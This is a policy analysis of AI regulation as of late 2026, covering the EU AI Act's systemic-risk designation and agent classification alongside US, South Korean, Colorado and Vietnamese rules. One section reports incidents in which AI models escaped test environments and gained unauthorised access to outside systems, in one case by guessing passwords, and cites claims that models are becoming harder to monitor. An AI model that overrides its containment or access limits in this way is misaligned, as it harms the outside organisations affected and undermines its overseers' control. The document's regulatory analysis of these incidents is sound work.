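Designation is a catch-all that lets the Commission put a model in the systemic-risk class even if its training compute was far below 10^25 FLOP. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria:

- the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute
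- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- its results on capability tests, how easily it learns new tasks, how autonomously it works and which tools it can use
- its reach, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it
- the number of registered end users.

These criteria capture much of what training compute doesn't measure. A distilled model can score well on capability tests, and an agent can be autonomous regardless of how much compute was used to train it. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, would have been an obvious candidate for the tier when it appeared in January 2025. It rivalled OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several tests and topped app stores within days, but the tier's rules didn't apply until that August.

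The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. Under *Article 90*, as published by the European Commission, the panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The implementing rules on EUR-Lex require at least a simple majority of the panel to support the alert. The power also covers models that the Commission did not previously know about or whose providers failed to notify it, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 113 Subsequent classificaton of AI models with systemic risk*.

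As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have designated any model in this way. Its public accounts of the first months of enforcement describe requests for information but no designations. One likely reason is that the panel started late. In July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts for a year, until its own enforcement powers began (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*). But it appointed the experts only in June 2026, so for about ten of those twelve months nobody could send an alert (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). The internal note on priorities for 2026 also gave the systemic-risk criteria a low priority.

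A catch-all may have some effect even when unused, since a provider whose model falls just below the threshold knows that the Commission could still move the model into the higher tier. But until the Commission acts, the provider has only the basic duties. It doesn't have to evaluate the model for dangerous capabilities or report incidents, so the Commission must find evidence for the move elsewhere. The Commission faces the same problem with unlisted uses under Annex III.

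A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months if it has new and detailed reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. That list should eventually let outsiders check whether the Commission uses its power to designate models.

### The American thresholds

California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law.

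| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Revenue test for the main duties | None | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year |
| Officials can add a model below the line | Yes | No | No |
| Start | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Llama 3.1 405B is above the European threshold and below both American ones. Because of the revenue test, a start-up could train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and still avoid most of California's duties, although the expense makes this rare. Large developers in California must publish a safety framework, explain how they have assessed catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state.

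Neither California nor New York gave its officials a power like the EU's power to designate models. California's technology department must review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. New York's legislature tried to close one loophole. The version of its bill passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the developer spent more than $5 million on the distillation. That rule is precise but addresses a known problem, whereas the EU can also use designation to deal with problems that legislators haven't thought of. The US federal government has used export controls against two particular models instead of setting a general threshold.

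### Models that escaped during testing

A company may use a model for months before selling it, and in 2026 this period was dangerous. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes several incidents. In May, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In September, Google reported that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems after finding information online and guessing passwords. The model had apparently treated those systems as part of the exercise.

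*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which AI models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. Anthropic had first reported access to three organisations. Its testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that the outside systems were real.

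### Whether the Act covers models under test

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on AI models before their providers place them on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, an exception reproduced in Springlex's *Article 52 Procedure*.

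The Act applies to providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union", according to the text of Article 2 in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026). On a narrow reading, a model that only a company's own staff have used isn't yet on the market, so the Act's duties haven't begun. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, describes the Act as product legislation and sees no clear consensus on how the Commission's powers apply to unreleased models.

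The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system, for its intended purpose, that a provider runs outside the laboratory to collect data. If an agent breaks into a real company during a test planned for the laboratory, the provider could fairly argue that the accident doesn't turn the test into a field trial.

The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Other parts of the Act support this view. A provider must notify the Commission as soon as it knows that a model will cross the compute threshold, which can be before training begins. According to the preamble, providers should also evaluate a model before first releasing it. It would make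 little sense to require this work but ignore what went wrong during it.

The preamble also says that the duties for models don't apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others, as long as people's rights aren't affected. A break-in at another organisation could well affect those rights, for example if the model read personal data, and the exemption would then not apply.

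The narrow reading seems to fit the wording better if the company never releases the model. The Commission's case is much stronger if the company later sells the model in the EU, because the company must then show that it assessed the risks properly, and an escape during testing is highly relevant evidence. If the model was already on sale during the test, the exemption shouldn't apply, since it covers only work before release. The outcome may therefore depend on which models were involved and when each went on the market.

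Developers test for dangerous capabilities to find them before criminals do. Under the broader reading, a company would risk a fine for every failed test, so it may run fewer tests or report fewer failures. But the companies in these cases could have checked whether the test machines had internet access, a small precaution given the harm an escaped model could do.

California's SB 53 leaves less room for this dispute because it requires a large developer's safety framework to cover its internal use of frontier models. The developer must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. However, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so a developer might not have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

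### The Commission's questions and planned investigations

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Its main powers are to demand documents under Article 91, run its own evaluations under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93, according to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

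| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 August | Enforcement powers begin |
| 24 August | First formal requests for information to model providers |
| October | Specific requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents |
| November | Further questions to both companies |
| December or January | Possible start of formal investigations |

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* explains that the August requests included extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes the requests as the first use of the new powers and says they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

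OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The scientific panel helped write the questions that followed. The Commission asked the companies to list every instance in which a model had breached containment, and to say whether this affected the EU and what they had since changed in their risk assessments and safety practices. Uuk reports that in November it also asked about claims that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

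*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could begin that month or be delayed until January. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which is the Commission's broader reading. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the replies.

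According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act required on the RubyGems incident. This suggests that the Commission already treats escapes during testing as reportable. But both of OpenAI's incidents happened before the Commission gained the power to impose fines in August, although the duties had applied for almost a year. OpenAI could argue that the new power doesn't cover earlier incidents. The Commission could answer that a missing report or an inadequate risk assessment is a continuing failure.

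OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to show compliance. They committed to reassessing risks after serious incidents and reporting cyber incidents. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators could examine whether the companies kept these commitments. That would be easier than arguing about when a model enters the market, though it would not help with a company that hasn't signed.

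The AI Office's evaluation unit has only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Another difficulty, according to Martino Lena, is that providers still largely decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive safety test and when to stop testing. Even an inspector with full access to a model may therefore have no independent standard to judge it against.

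The available remedies also suit products better than research. The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market, but this has no effect on a model that was never there. Pandit notes that a provider can also say it has shut down the model and moved to another. He suggests that regulators specify which precautions they could demand, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the problem.

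## AI agents without a fixed purpose

The duties on general-purpose models fall on the companies that provide them. A firm that sells an AI agent built on such a model is selling an AI system, and the system's risk class still depends mainly on its intended purpose. An agent plans a series of steps, carries them out with tools such as email, web browsers and databases, and adjusts its plan as results come in. An office could use the same agent to write code, rank job applicants and pay invoices, and the seller might not know.

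*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts common agents into nine categories and identifies which EU laws apply to each. Most of these agents have the same basic design, a language model that can operate other software, but the AI Act's requirements for them differ widely.

| What the agent does | Usual status under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Summarises meeting notes | Unlisted |
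| Writes and tests code | Unlisted |
| Checks invoices and triggers payments | Unlisted |
| Assesses whether a person is creditworthy | High-risk |
| Screens CVs and ranks candidates | High-risk |
| Suggests diagnoses | High-risk, as a medical device |

The provider of a general AI agent has to settle its risk class before the customer decides what to use it for. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, a provider must assess a system's intended use before putting it on the market, and a high-risk system must comply from that moment. That works for software that only screens CVs, but a customer who buys a general agent may later connect it to a payroll system or a database of applicants.

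Some risky uses of agents aren't listed. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business in its office. The agent found suppliers and managed stock, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to anyone who pressed for them. In a later trial at the Wall Street Journal, it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. These losses were trivial, but an agent that pays a large company's bills isn't listed either, because Annex III mostly covers decisions about people.

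### No separate category for agents

The AI Act doesn't define agents. The Commission's help desk for the Act, which Gardhouse and colleagues quote, says that an agent contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system because it usually has some form of interface. The Act's definition of an AI system includes "varying levels of autonomy", which fits agents well. An agent is therefore classed like any other AI system and falls into the remainder unless its purpose is a listed use or it belongs to a regulated product.

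Nannini and colleagues consider this a deliberate choice by legislators, who wanted a definition that would not need rewriting whenever the technology changed. It also means a firm can't escape a category for agents by calling its product an assistant. But it left providers with little guidance. As of early 2026, the AI Office had published nothing specifically about agents, and the help desk described its views on them as preliminary.

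An agent's autonomy has little effect on its class, since a listed use stays on the list even if a manager approves the agent's decisions. DIHK, which represents German chambers of commerce, asked the Commission to take autonomy into account. An agent that acts alone can do more damage before anyone notices, but if autonomy counted, a provider could lower its product's class by adding an approval button that busy managers click without reading. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance* reports that the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a campaign group, has a similar worry and wants the guidelines to put more emphasis on people's tendency to rely too heavily on an AI system's proposals.

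### How paragraph 12 works

Until May 2026, it was unclear whether a provider could keep a general agent out of the high-risk class by describing it in neutral terms. Gardhouse and colleagues note that authorities might have had to accept the description, or might have been free to look at how customers used the agent. In April, Nannini and colleagues advised companies offering general agent platforms either to restrict the intended purpose by contract and technical means, or to design for the strictest class they could foresee.

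The Commission addressed the problem in paragraph 12 of its draft. The Act defines intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. In the European Commission's reading, an authority would apply this definition to a general system roughly as follows:

1. It collects everything the provider has written about the system, including contracts, usage policies and advertising.
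2. It asks whether these materials present the system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions".
3. If they do, it checks whether they also consistently limit the system's application or exclude high-risk uses.
4. If they don't, it treats high-risk uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The system is then high-risk.
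5. If the terms of service do exclude high-risk uses, it compares them with the provider's examples and marketing. A bare exclusion fails if the rest of the presentation promotes those uses.

The European Commission's draft guidelines reverse the default for general-purpose systems. If the provider never mentions recruitment, a mathematics tutor stays unlisted but a general office agent is high-risk, because recruitment is part of office work. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) describes this as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. It says the test for escaping the presumption may be demanding, because many providers advertise their general products for human resources, legal research or public-sector decisions.

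A firm that wants to keep its agent out of the high-risk class only has to rule out the listed uses, clearly and in all its materials. This is simpler than the FDA's De Novo route, which requires evidence, and by the earlier calculation an easy exit helps justify a strict default. But it produces no evidence, so officials learn nothing about how well the agent would have screened applicants.

Paragraph 12 also closely resembles the Council's position of December 2022, and the rule about bare exclusions addresses the standard disclaimers that critics of that position feared. But legislators left the Council's version out of the final Act, so the Commission is now reaching much the same result through non-binding guidelines.

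### Objections to the Commission's reading

BSA, a trade association for business software companies, argues in its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) that paragraph 12 and two related paragraphs "effectively eliminate" general-purpose AI systems as a category. Article 25 of the Act offers some support for this view. It refers to general-purpose AI systems not classified as high-risk, so legislators evidently expected some to stay outside that class. But the objection goes too far, because a general-purpose system would still fall outside the high-risk class if its provider consistently excluded the listed uses.

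DIHK asked for a clearer line between intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, and the draft is more open to criticism on this point. Paragraph 10 defines foreseeable misuse as outside the intended purpose, but two paragraphs later the Commission uses what is reasonably foreseeable to help decide what the purpose is. The two passages can be reconciled if a provider has advertised its agent for any office task, because using it to filter applications is then not misuse. They are harder to reconcile if the provider described a fairly limited product and customers found other uses for it. The EU's Court of Justice may eventually have to decide when a provider's silence about a use makes that use part of the intended purpose.

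BSA also asked for examples of adequate contract terms, which seems fair because the draft requires providers to describe limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" but includes no sample wording for a general agent. The Commission could still change the paragraph. Slaughter and May's *A Look at the Annex 1 and 3 EU AI Act Guidelines* notes that the final version has no formal timetable, although the plan is to agree it before the high-risk rules start in December 2027.

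Few providers of general agents are likely to accept the high-risk class and try to comply, because most will find it much easier to exclude the listed uses. Article 15 requires them to declare how accurate a high-risk system is, and Gardhouse and colleagues point out that accuracy requires a clear standard for a correct answer. A provider can test a credit-scoring tool against loans that customers did or didn't repay, but it has no such test for an agent meant to do "any office task". Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts after release in ways that nobody can trace.

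### One employer and three sets of terms

Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for one job and tells its office agent to pick the best 30. Filtering candidates is a listed high-risk use. The exemption for minor tasks doesn't apply, because the agent evaluates people and largely determines who gets an interview. According to Slaughter and May, the exemption could cover a system that only organises CVs into a searchable database or schedules interviews. A system that helps an applicant tailor a CV isn't high-risk, because the applicant starts the process and the employer doesn't control it. The same general agent could do all of these tasks.

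The system that filters the applications must have a provider, whose duties include risk management, technical documentation and testing. Under Article 25(1), another company takes over this role if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The third route is the relevant one here, and the outcome depends on what the agent's seller has told its customers. The following three sets of terms are invented.

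| What the seller's materials contain | Provider of the filtering system | Help the seller owes the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised for any office task, with a video of a manager shortlisting candidates; the terms of service forbid recruitment | Seller | The normal duties of a provider |
| Described everywhere as a tool for email, calendars and travel; no mention of high-risk uses | Employer | Cooperation under Article 25(2) |
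| Advertised for general office work, but all materials exclude the listed uses and tell customers not to adapt the agent for them | Employer | None under Article 25(2) |

Under the first set of terms, the video overrides the disclaimer. The agent was already high-risk when the seller put it on the market, so the employer hasn't changed the agent's class. The employer is only a deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system, and has lighter duties, such as assigning someone competent to oversee the agent.

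The second seller has limited its product without mentioning high-risk uses, and paragraph 12 appears to allow this. The employer becomes the provider because it has given the agent a new purpose. Under Article 25(2), as legislators amended it in 2026, the seller must then cooperate. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, this cooperation includes technical documentation good enough to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failures, and targeted access for testing. A seller that relied on a vaguer description, such as "works with your documents", would be taking a risk, because that description could cover CVs.

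The third seller doesn't have to give any of this help, because it told customers not to adapt the agent and so opted out under Article 25(2). A careful seller can therefore use the same exclusion both to keep its agent out of the high-risk class and to avoid helping a customer who ignores the exclusion. The employer then has all the duties of a provider for a product it didn't build and probably can't inspect. In practice, it would have to stop using the agent for this job and buy software made for recruitment. That result is defensible for an employer that read the terms and ignored them, but harsh for a small firm that never read them.

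Gardhouse and colleagues see a more general problem with dividing responsibility this way, because the company that trained the model knows most about how it works, while the employer knows most about the job and the applicants. Some risks appear only when someone connects a particular model to particular tools in a particular office, so the company and the employer need to exchange information. The amended Article 25(2) encourages this, but any seller can opt out with a carefully worded statement.

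### Whether one request changes an agent's purpose

The answers in the table assume that an employer changes the agent's purpose by using it for something new. BSA takes a broader view and argues that any high-risk use of a general-purpose system by a customer changes its purpose, since the seller may be unable to control or see that use. On that reading, the employer would be the provider in all three cases, even the one in which it did what the seller's video showed, and paragraph 12 would have almost no effect.

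*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion in its example of an employee who uses a general agent to filter applications. It places the duties on the agent's provider, even though the user started the high-risk use. It relies partly on the Commission's statement that human involvement cannot change the purpose for which a provider intends a system. In context, that statement is about people who check or approve an agent's work. It doesn't stop a customer from changing the purpose, which Article 25 expressly allows for. The paper's conclusion is right for agents that sellers market for everything, and paragraph 12 supports it there. It is wrong for agents under the second and third sets of terms.

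It is also unclear how much a customer has to do before it counts as a provider. An employer that connects the agent to its applicant database and writes standing instructions for ranking candidates has clearly given it a new purpose. A recruiter who pastes in five CVs without telling anyone may have done so too, but it would be odd to treat the company as a provider for that reason. According to CADE, CDT Europe asked the Commission to specify when deployers take on a provider's responsibilities. The European Commission says in a footnote to the draft that it is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

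### Whether linked systems are all high-risk

Companies often connect several agents. For example, one reads incoming mail, another looks things up and a third writes the reply. Bisconti and colleagues understand the draft guidelines to mean that the whole combination is high-risk if linked actions connect several AI systems in one use. They add that this could make all general-purpose models high-risk, though they stress that the guidelines are a draft.

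Paragraph 75 of the European Commission's text bars splitting a high-risk product into harmless-looking parts. This rule covers agents that work together only if their linked actions serve an intended high-risk purpose. Under paragraph 76, parts that are genuinely separable and don't contribute to that purpose stay outside the high-risk class. The class applies to AI systems, not to the models inside them, so building a model into a recruitment agent doesn't make the model high-risk.

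For example, an employer might link an agent that extracts qualifications from CVs, one that ranks the candidates, and one that books meeting rooms for the whole company. The first two form a single high-risk system because the ranking depends on the extracted data. The extraction agent could have qualified for the exemption for narrow procedural tasks if it had only filled a database for people to search. The booking agent stays outside the high-risk system even if it reserves the rooms for interviews, because it does not influence who is invited.

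Paragraph 90 is the likely source of the broader reading. There the Commission withdraws the exemption for minor tasks from any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating the condition about a high-risk purpose. Taken literally, this means that a tool that only detects duplicate applications would lose its exemption as soon as an agent used it. But the exemption matters only for systems that already have a listed use, so even this reading couldn't make an unlisted system high-risk. The omission looks like careless drafting, because the paragraph also cites paragraph 72, which covers a different subject, when it presumably means paragraph 75. BSA has asked the Commission to revise paragraph 90.

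### Exclusions that exist only on paper

Critics of paragraph 12 can object that it will change documents more than behaviour. A seller could exclude recruitment in its brochures and contracts without altering the agent, which would still filter CVs on request. Employers would go on using it, and rejected applicants would rarely find out. Since the agent would no longer be classed as high-risk, the seller wouldn't have to monitor such uses or report the harm they caused. Responsibility would move from one company with engineers and lawyers to thousands of employers, many of which have neither. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a similar pattern in the United States, where some software companies have made users responsible for managing risks they had little practical control over.

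The Commission's defenders can reply that a seller with a consistent exclusion has to stop advertising to personnel departments, which are valuable customers. An authority can check this by reading the seller's website instead of inspecting the agent. Large employers also have legal departments that will notice who becomes the provider, and the threat of taking on a provider's duties may be enough to make these employers stop the practice.

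This reply is less convincing for small employers, and it would be stronger if sellers also had to build the exclusion into the product. Nannini and colleagues recommend technical limits as well as contractual ones, and give the example of an email agent that can read messages but not send or delete them. Under paragraph 12, however, an authority judges a seller mainly by its materials. The ban on sexual deepfakes and the EPA's rules on significant new uses go further and require sellers to act against misuse by their customers.

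Similar duties would be difficult for a seller whose agent runs entirely on its customers' own computers, and BSA's point about visibility is a good one in that case. A company that hosts its agent and already blocks requests for malicious code could probably also block requests to rank job applicants. But it would have to examine more of its customers' private work, and it would sometimes block a teacher who only wanted help with a class exercise on writing CVs.

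## Unlisted systems in South Korean, Colorado and other AI laws

The EU AI Act classifies an AI agent mainly by what its seller says it is for. Colorado's legislature chose a test based on how much a system influences an important decision about a person. South Korea combined a list of areas with a test of impact. Vietnam, Brazil and Canada have written other variants, but only Vietnam's is in force.

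| Text | Latest status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force since 22 January |
| Colorado's 2024 AI Act | Repealed in May, before it took effect |
| Colorado's replacement, SB 26-189 | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | In force since 1 March |
| Brazil's bill 2338/2023 | Still before the lower house in October |
| Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Lapsed in January 2025 |

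### South Korea's open-ended list

The Korean law's main duties apply to "high-impact" AI. According to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a system is high-impact if it could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and is used in a listed area. The ten listed areas are energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, biometric analysis for criminal investigations, judgments about individuals, transport, government decisions that affect the public, and the assessment of schoolchildren.

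The entry on judgments about individuals is much looser than anything in the EU's Annex III. It covers evaluations with a significant impact on a person's rights and obligations, "such as employment and loan assessments". Jobs and loans are only examples, so the entry is a small catch-all for other evaluations with that kind of impact.

An eleventh entry lets the government add "other areas" by presidential decree if they significantly affect life, physical safety or basic human rights. This power is wider than the European Commission's, which can add uses only within Annex III's eight existing areas. The government also needs no vote in the National Assembly and doesn't have to show that a new area is as risky as the listed ones. It doesn't appear to have used the power yet, since *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (정, 2026), a lawyer's column from August, still advises companies to check their systems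 against ten areas.

A system in a listed area isn't automatically high-impact. According to the column, the ministry's guidelines also require the company to consider how serious, widespread and frequent the harm could be, what would happen if the system failed, and how much people actually intervene. Software that corrects spelling in CVs would therefore not be high-impact, while software that ranks applicants probably would be. Human involvement can lower a system's class in South Korea, but under the Commission's draft guidelines it doesn't remove a use from the EU's list. Even in South Korea, the column warns, a manager's name on the approval form won't help much if the manager simply copies the AI's ranking.

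### Asking the ministry for a ruling

Article 33 requires every company that offers AI to check beforehand whether its system is high-impact. The company should record its reasons even if the answer is no, because otherwise it can't prove that it checked. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* lists fines, but none for skipping the check. An EU provider, by contrast, has to document its assessment only if it claims an exemption for a system with a listed use.

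If a company is still unsure after its own review, it can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm whether its system is high-impact. The company applies online with a description of the product and an outline of the training data. A reply can take a long time, and the ministry can extend the period, so the company has to allow for this when planning a launch. A free help desk also gives advice but doesn't decide whether a system is high-impact.

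The procedure gives a cautious company more certainty than the EU's guidelines can, and officials learn about some of the products at the edge of the list. The FDA gets similar information when a firm asks whether its device has a predicate. But a Korean company that would rather stay outside the high-impact class has little reason to ask, because it can rely on its own assessment, so the ministry will learn more from the requests about careful companies than about evasive ones. A ruling is also of limited use for a general agent, because customers may start using it in a listed area a month later.

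A company with a high-impact system must inform users, manage risks, arrange human oversight and be able to explain the main criteria behind the results. It must also try to assess the system's effect on people's rights. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which is small for a bank or a large technology company. The ministry's power to order a company to suspend or correct a violation probably matters more.

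A company that offers generative AI must tell users that it uses AI and label the output, even if the system is not high-impact. People affected by any AI system can also ask for an explanation of its results, as far as technically and reasonably possible, but DLA Piper lists no fine for refusing to give one.

### A separate class for powerful models

South Korea regulates the most powerful AI systems separately, whatever their use. The threshold is 10^26 FLOP of training compute, as in California and New York. The system must also use cutting-edge technology and pose a risk of significant effects on safety and fundamental rights. Its operator must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and report its safety measures to the ministry.

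These conditions make the class narrower than the EU's systemic-risk tier, where a model is presumed to qualify based on compute alone. A bill from August 2026 would let the Korean state designate models, as the Commission can, if they seriously threaten national security or public safety, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026).

### The first ten months in South Korea

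Companies have found the new classes hard to apply. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reports that the help desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September, including 212 about transparency duties and 117, about a quarter, about high-impact status. These enquiries show that a broadly worded list leaves much of the interpretation to companies, as Kaplow's account of general standards would predict. They were informal questions rather than Article 33 requests, and they don't show how many companies chose the wrong class. The law professor Sun Ji-won wants a binding law or decree, instead of a ministry notice, to define "significant impact".

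The entry on individual judgments has caused much of the doubt. The August column suggests that it could cover promotions and insurance underwriting. But at a seminar in November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won asked whether the law covers insurance pricing, automated investing and personnel decisions other than hiring (김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). Eleven members of the National Assembly have proposed adding AI that strongly influences job placement, the allocation of work and personnel management, which suggests that the existing entry does not clearly cover these uses.

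Kang also described a gap in whom the Act covers, separate from the list. The Act applies to companies that provide AI, or that offer products and services using it. A bank that builds its own loan-screening system could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and so has no duties, even though loan assessment is one of the two uses the entry names. An applicant might then never learn that software had scored the application. Kang said legislators should rule this reading out, without saying it was correct.

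Business groups see the same wording as a threat. *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (박, 2026) reports that the Korean business federation FKI has asked for 19 changes to the law and objects that AI for internal use faces the same rules as services for customers. That objection is reasonable for software that books meeting rooms but much weaker for loan screening, because an applicant suffers the same harm whether the bank built the software or bought it.

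Kang reported that some companies are considering their own "medium-risk" class for services that could harm consumers but probably aren't high-impact. This class would resemble the middle-risk default in EU law on laboratory tests, but it would be voluntary and have no outside reviewer.

Agents pose a further problem because they carry out many steps quickly, which can make it hard to find the step that caused an accident. One bill before the National Assembly would require companies to limit an agent's permissions in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. These duties depend on what an agent can do, so they would apply even if its seller had never decided on its purpose.

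The South Korean government aims to finish revising its guidelines on high-impact AI in January 2027 and to publish them by the middle of that year at the latest, according to 서울신문's *AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다* (이, 2026) reports that a study group began drafting amendments to the AI Basic Act in September. The Ministry of Science and ICT has promised a grace period of at least one year before it imposes fines, so companies have had little reason to test the law's boundaries in court.

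### Colorado's functional test

Colorado's 2024 Act covered any AI system that made, or was "a substantial factor in making", a consequential decision. These were decisions about education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. A system was a substantial factor if its output helped someone make the decision and could change the result. The Act exempted everyday tools such as spreadsheets and spam filters, but these tools lost their exemption if they became a substantial factor in such a decision.

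The test could therefore cover new technology, but only the legislature could add new kinds of decision. For any other AI system that dealt with consumers, the only requirement was to disclose that it was AI, unless this was obvious.

The Act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 despite reservations, and attempts to amend it in the 2025 session failed, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). The legislature then moved the start date from February to 30 June 2026. Industry criticised the Act heavily, and Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in federal court. The state's attorney general said he would not enforce it over the summer while its replacement was pending (Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*). A Trump administration order against state AI laws added to the pressure.

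On 14 May 2026, Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to concern about overregulation and says a bipartisan committee had recommended it. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News (2026) that the first one "was pretty aggressive".

Colorado's new law applies to "automated decision-making technology" that processes personal data and produces outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the law's duties begin when this technology is used to "materially influence" a consequential decision. Companies must meet transparency and documentation rules but no longer have to carry out impact assessments, and consumers gain certain rights. The attorney general must adopt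 rules on the disclosures by 1 January 2027, when the law is due to take effect unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

The legislature kept a functional test and dropped many of the duties. Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) describes the new law as lighter but still broad in its application. This suggests that the burden of the duties was a bigger obstacle than how the law defined its scope, although legislators narrowed the scope too. Neither version has yet applied to any decision, so Colorado offers no evidence of how well such a test works in practice.

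The seller of a tenant-screening tool may not know which of its customers use it in a way the law covers, because it can't see how each landlord uses the score. A landlord who rejects everyone with a score below 60 is plainly letting the software influence the decision, but another may glance at the score and then choose the applicant with the best references. Under the EU's approach, the seller at least knows the purpose it stated for the tool.

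### Vietnam's list by prime ministerial decision

Vietnam's law sorts AI systems into three classes. According to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, high-risk systems are those that may significantly harm life, health, the lawful rights and interests of people or organisations, national or public interests, or national security. Because this definition is broad, the law requires the Prime Minister to issue a list of high-risk systems. Medium-risk systems are mainly those that could mislead or manipulate users who don't realise they are dealing with AI. All other systems are low-risk and subject to very few duties. Providers classify their own systems and can ask the science ministry for guidance if they can't decide which class applies.

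Vietnam's AI law took effect four months before its list of high-risk systems was issued. The Prime Minister signed a decree with classification criteria on 30 April and issued the list on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert's *Prime Minister issued Decision promulgating List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems*). Even so, less than five months passed between the start of the public consultation and the final list. If later additions are as quick, Vietnam's lenient default will be easier to defend. The drawback is that one official can list almost anything by calling it a threat to the public interest.

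Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (National Assembly, 2025) gives systems already in operation 12 to 18 months to comply, depending on the field, and lets them keep running in the meantime if they don't pose serious risks. This is stricter than the EU's treatment of old systems, many of which can stay exempt until their design changes.

### Brazil's bill and Canada's lapsed one

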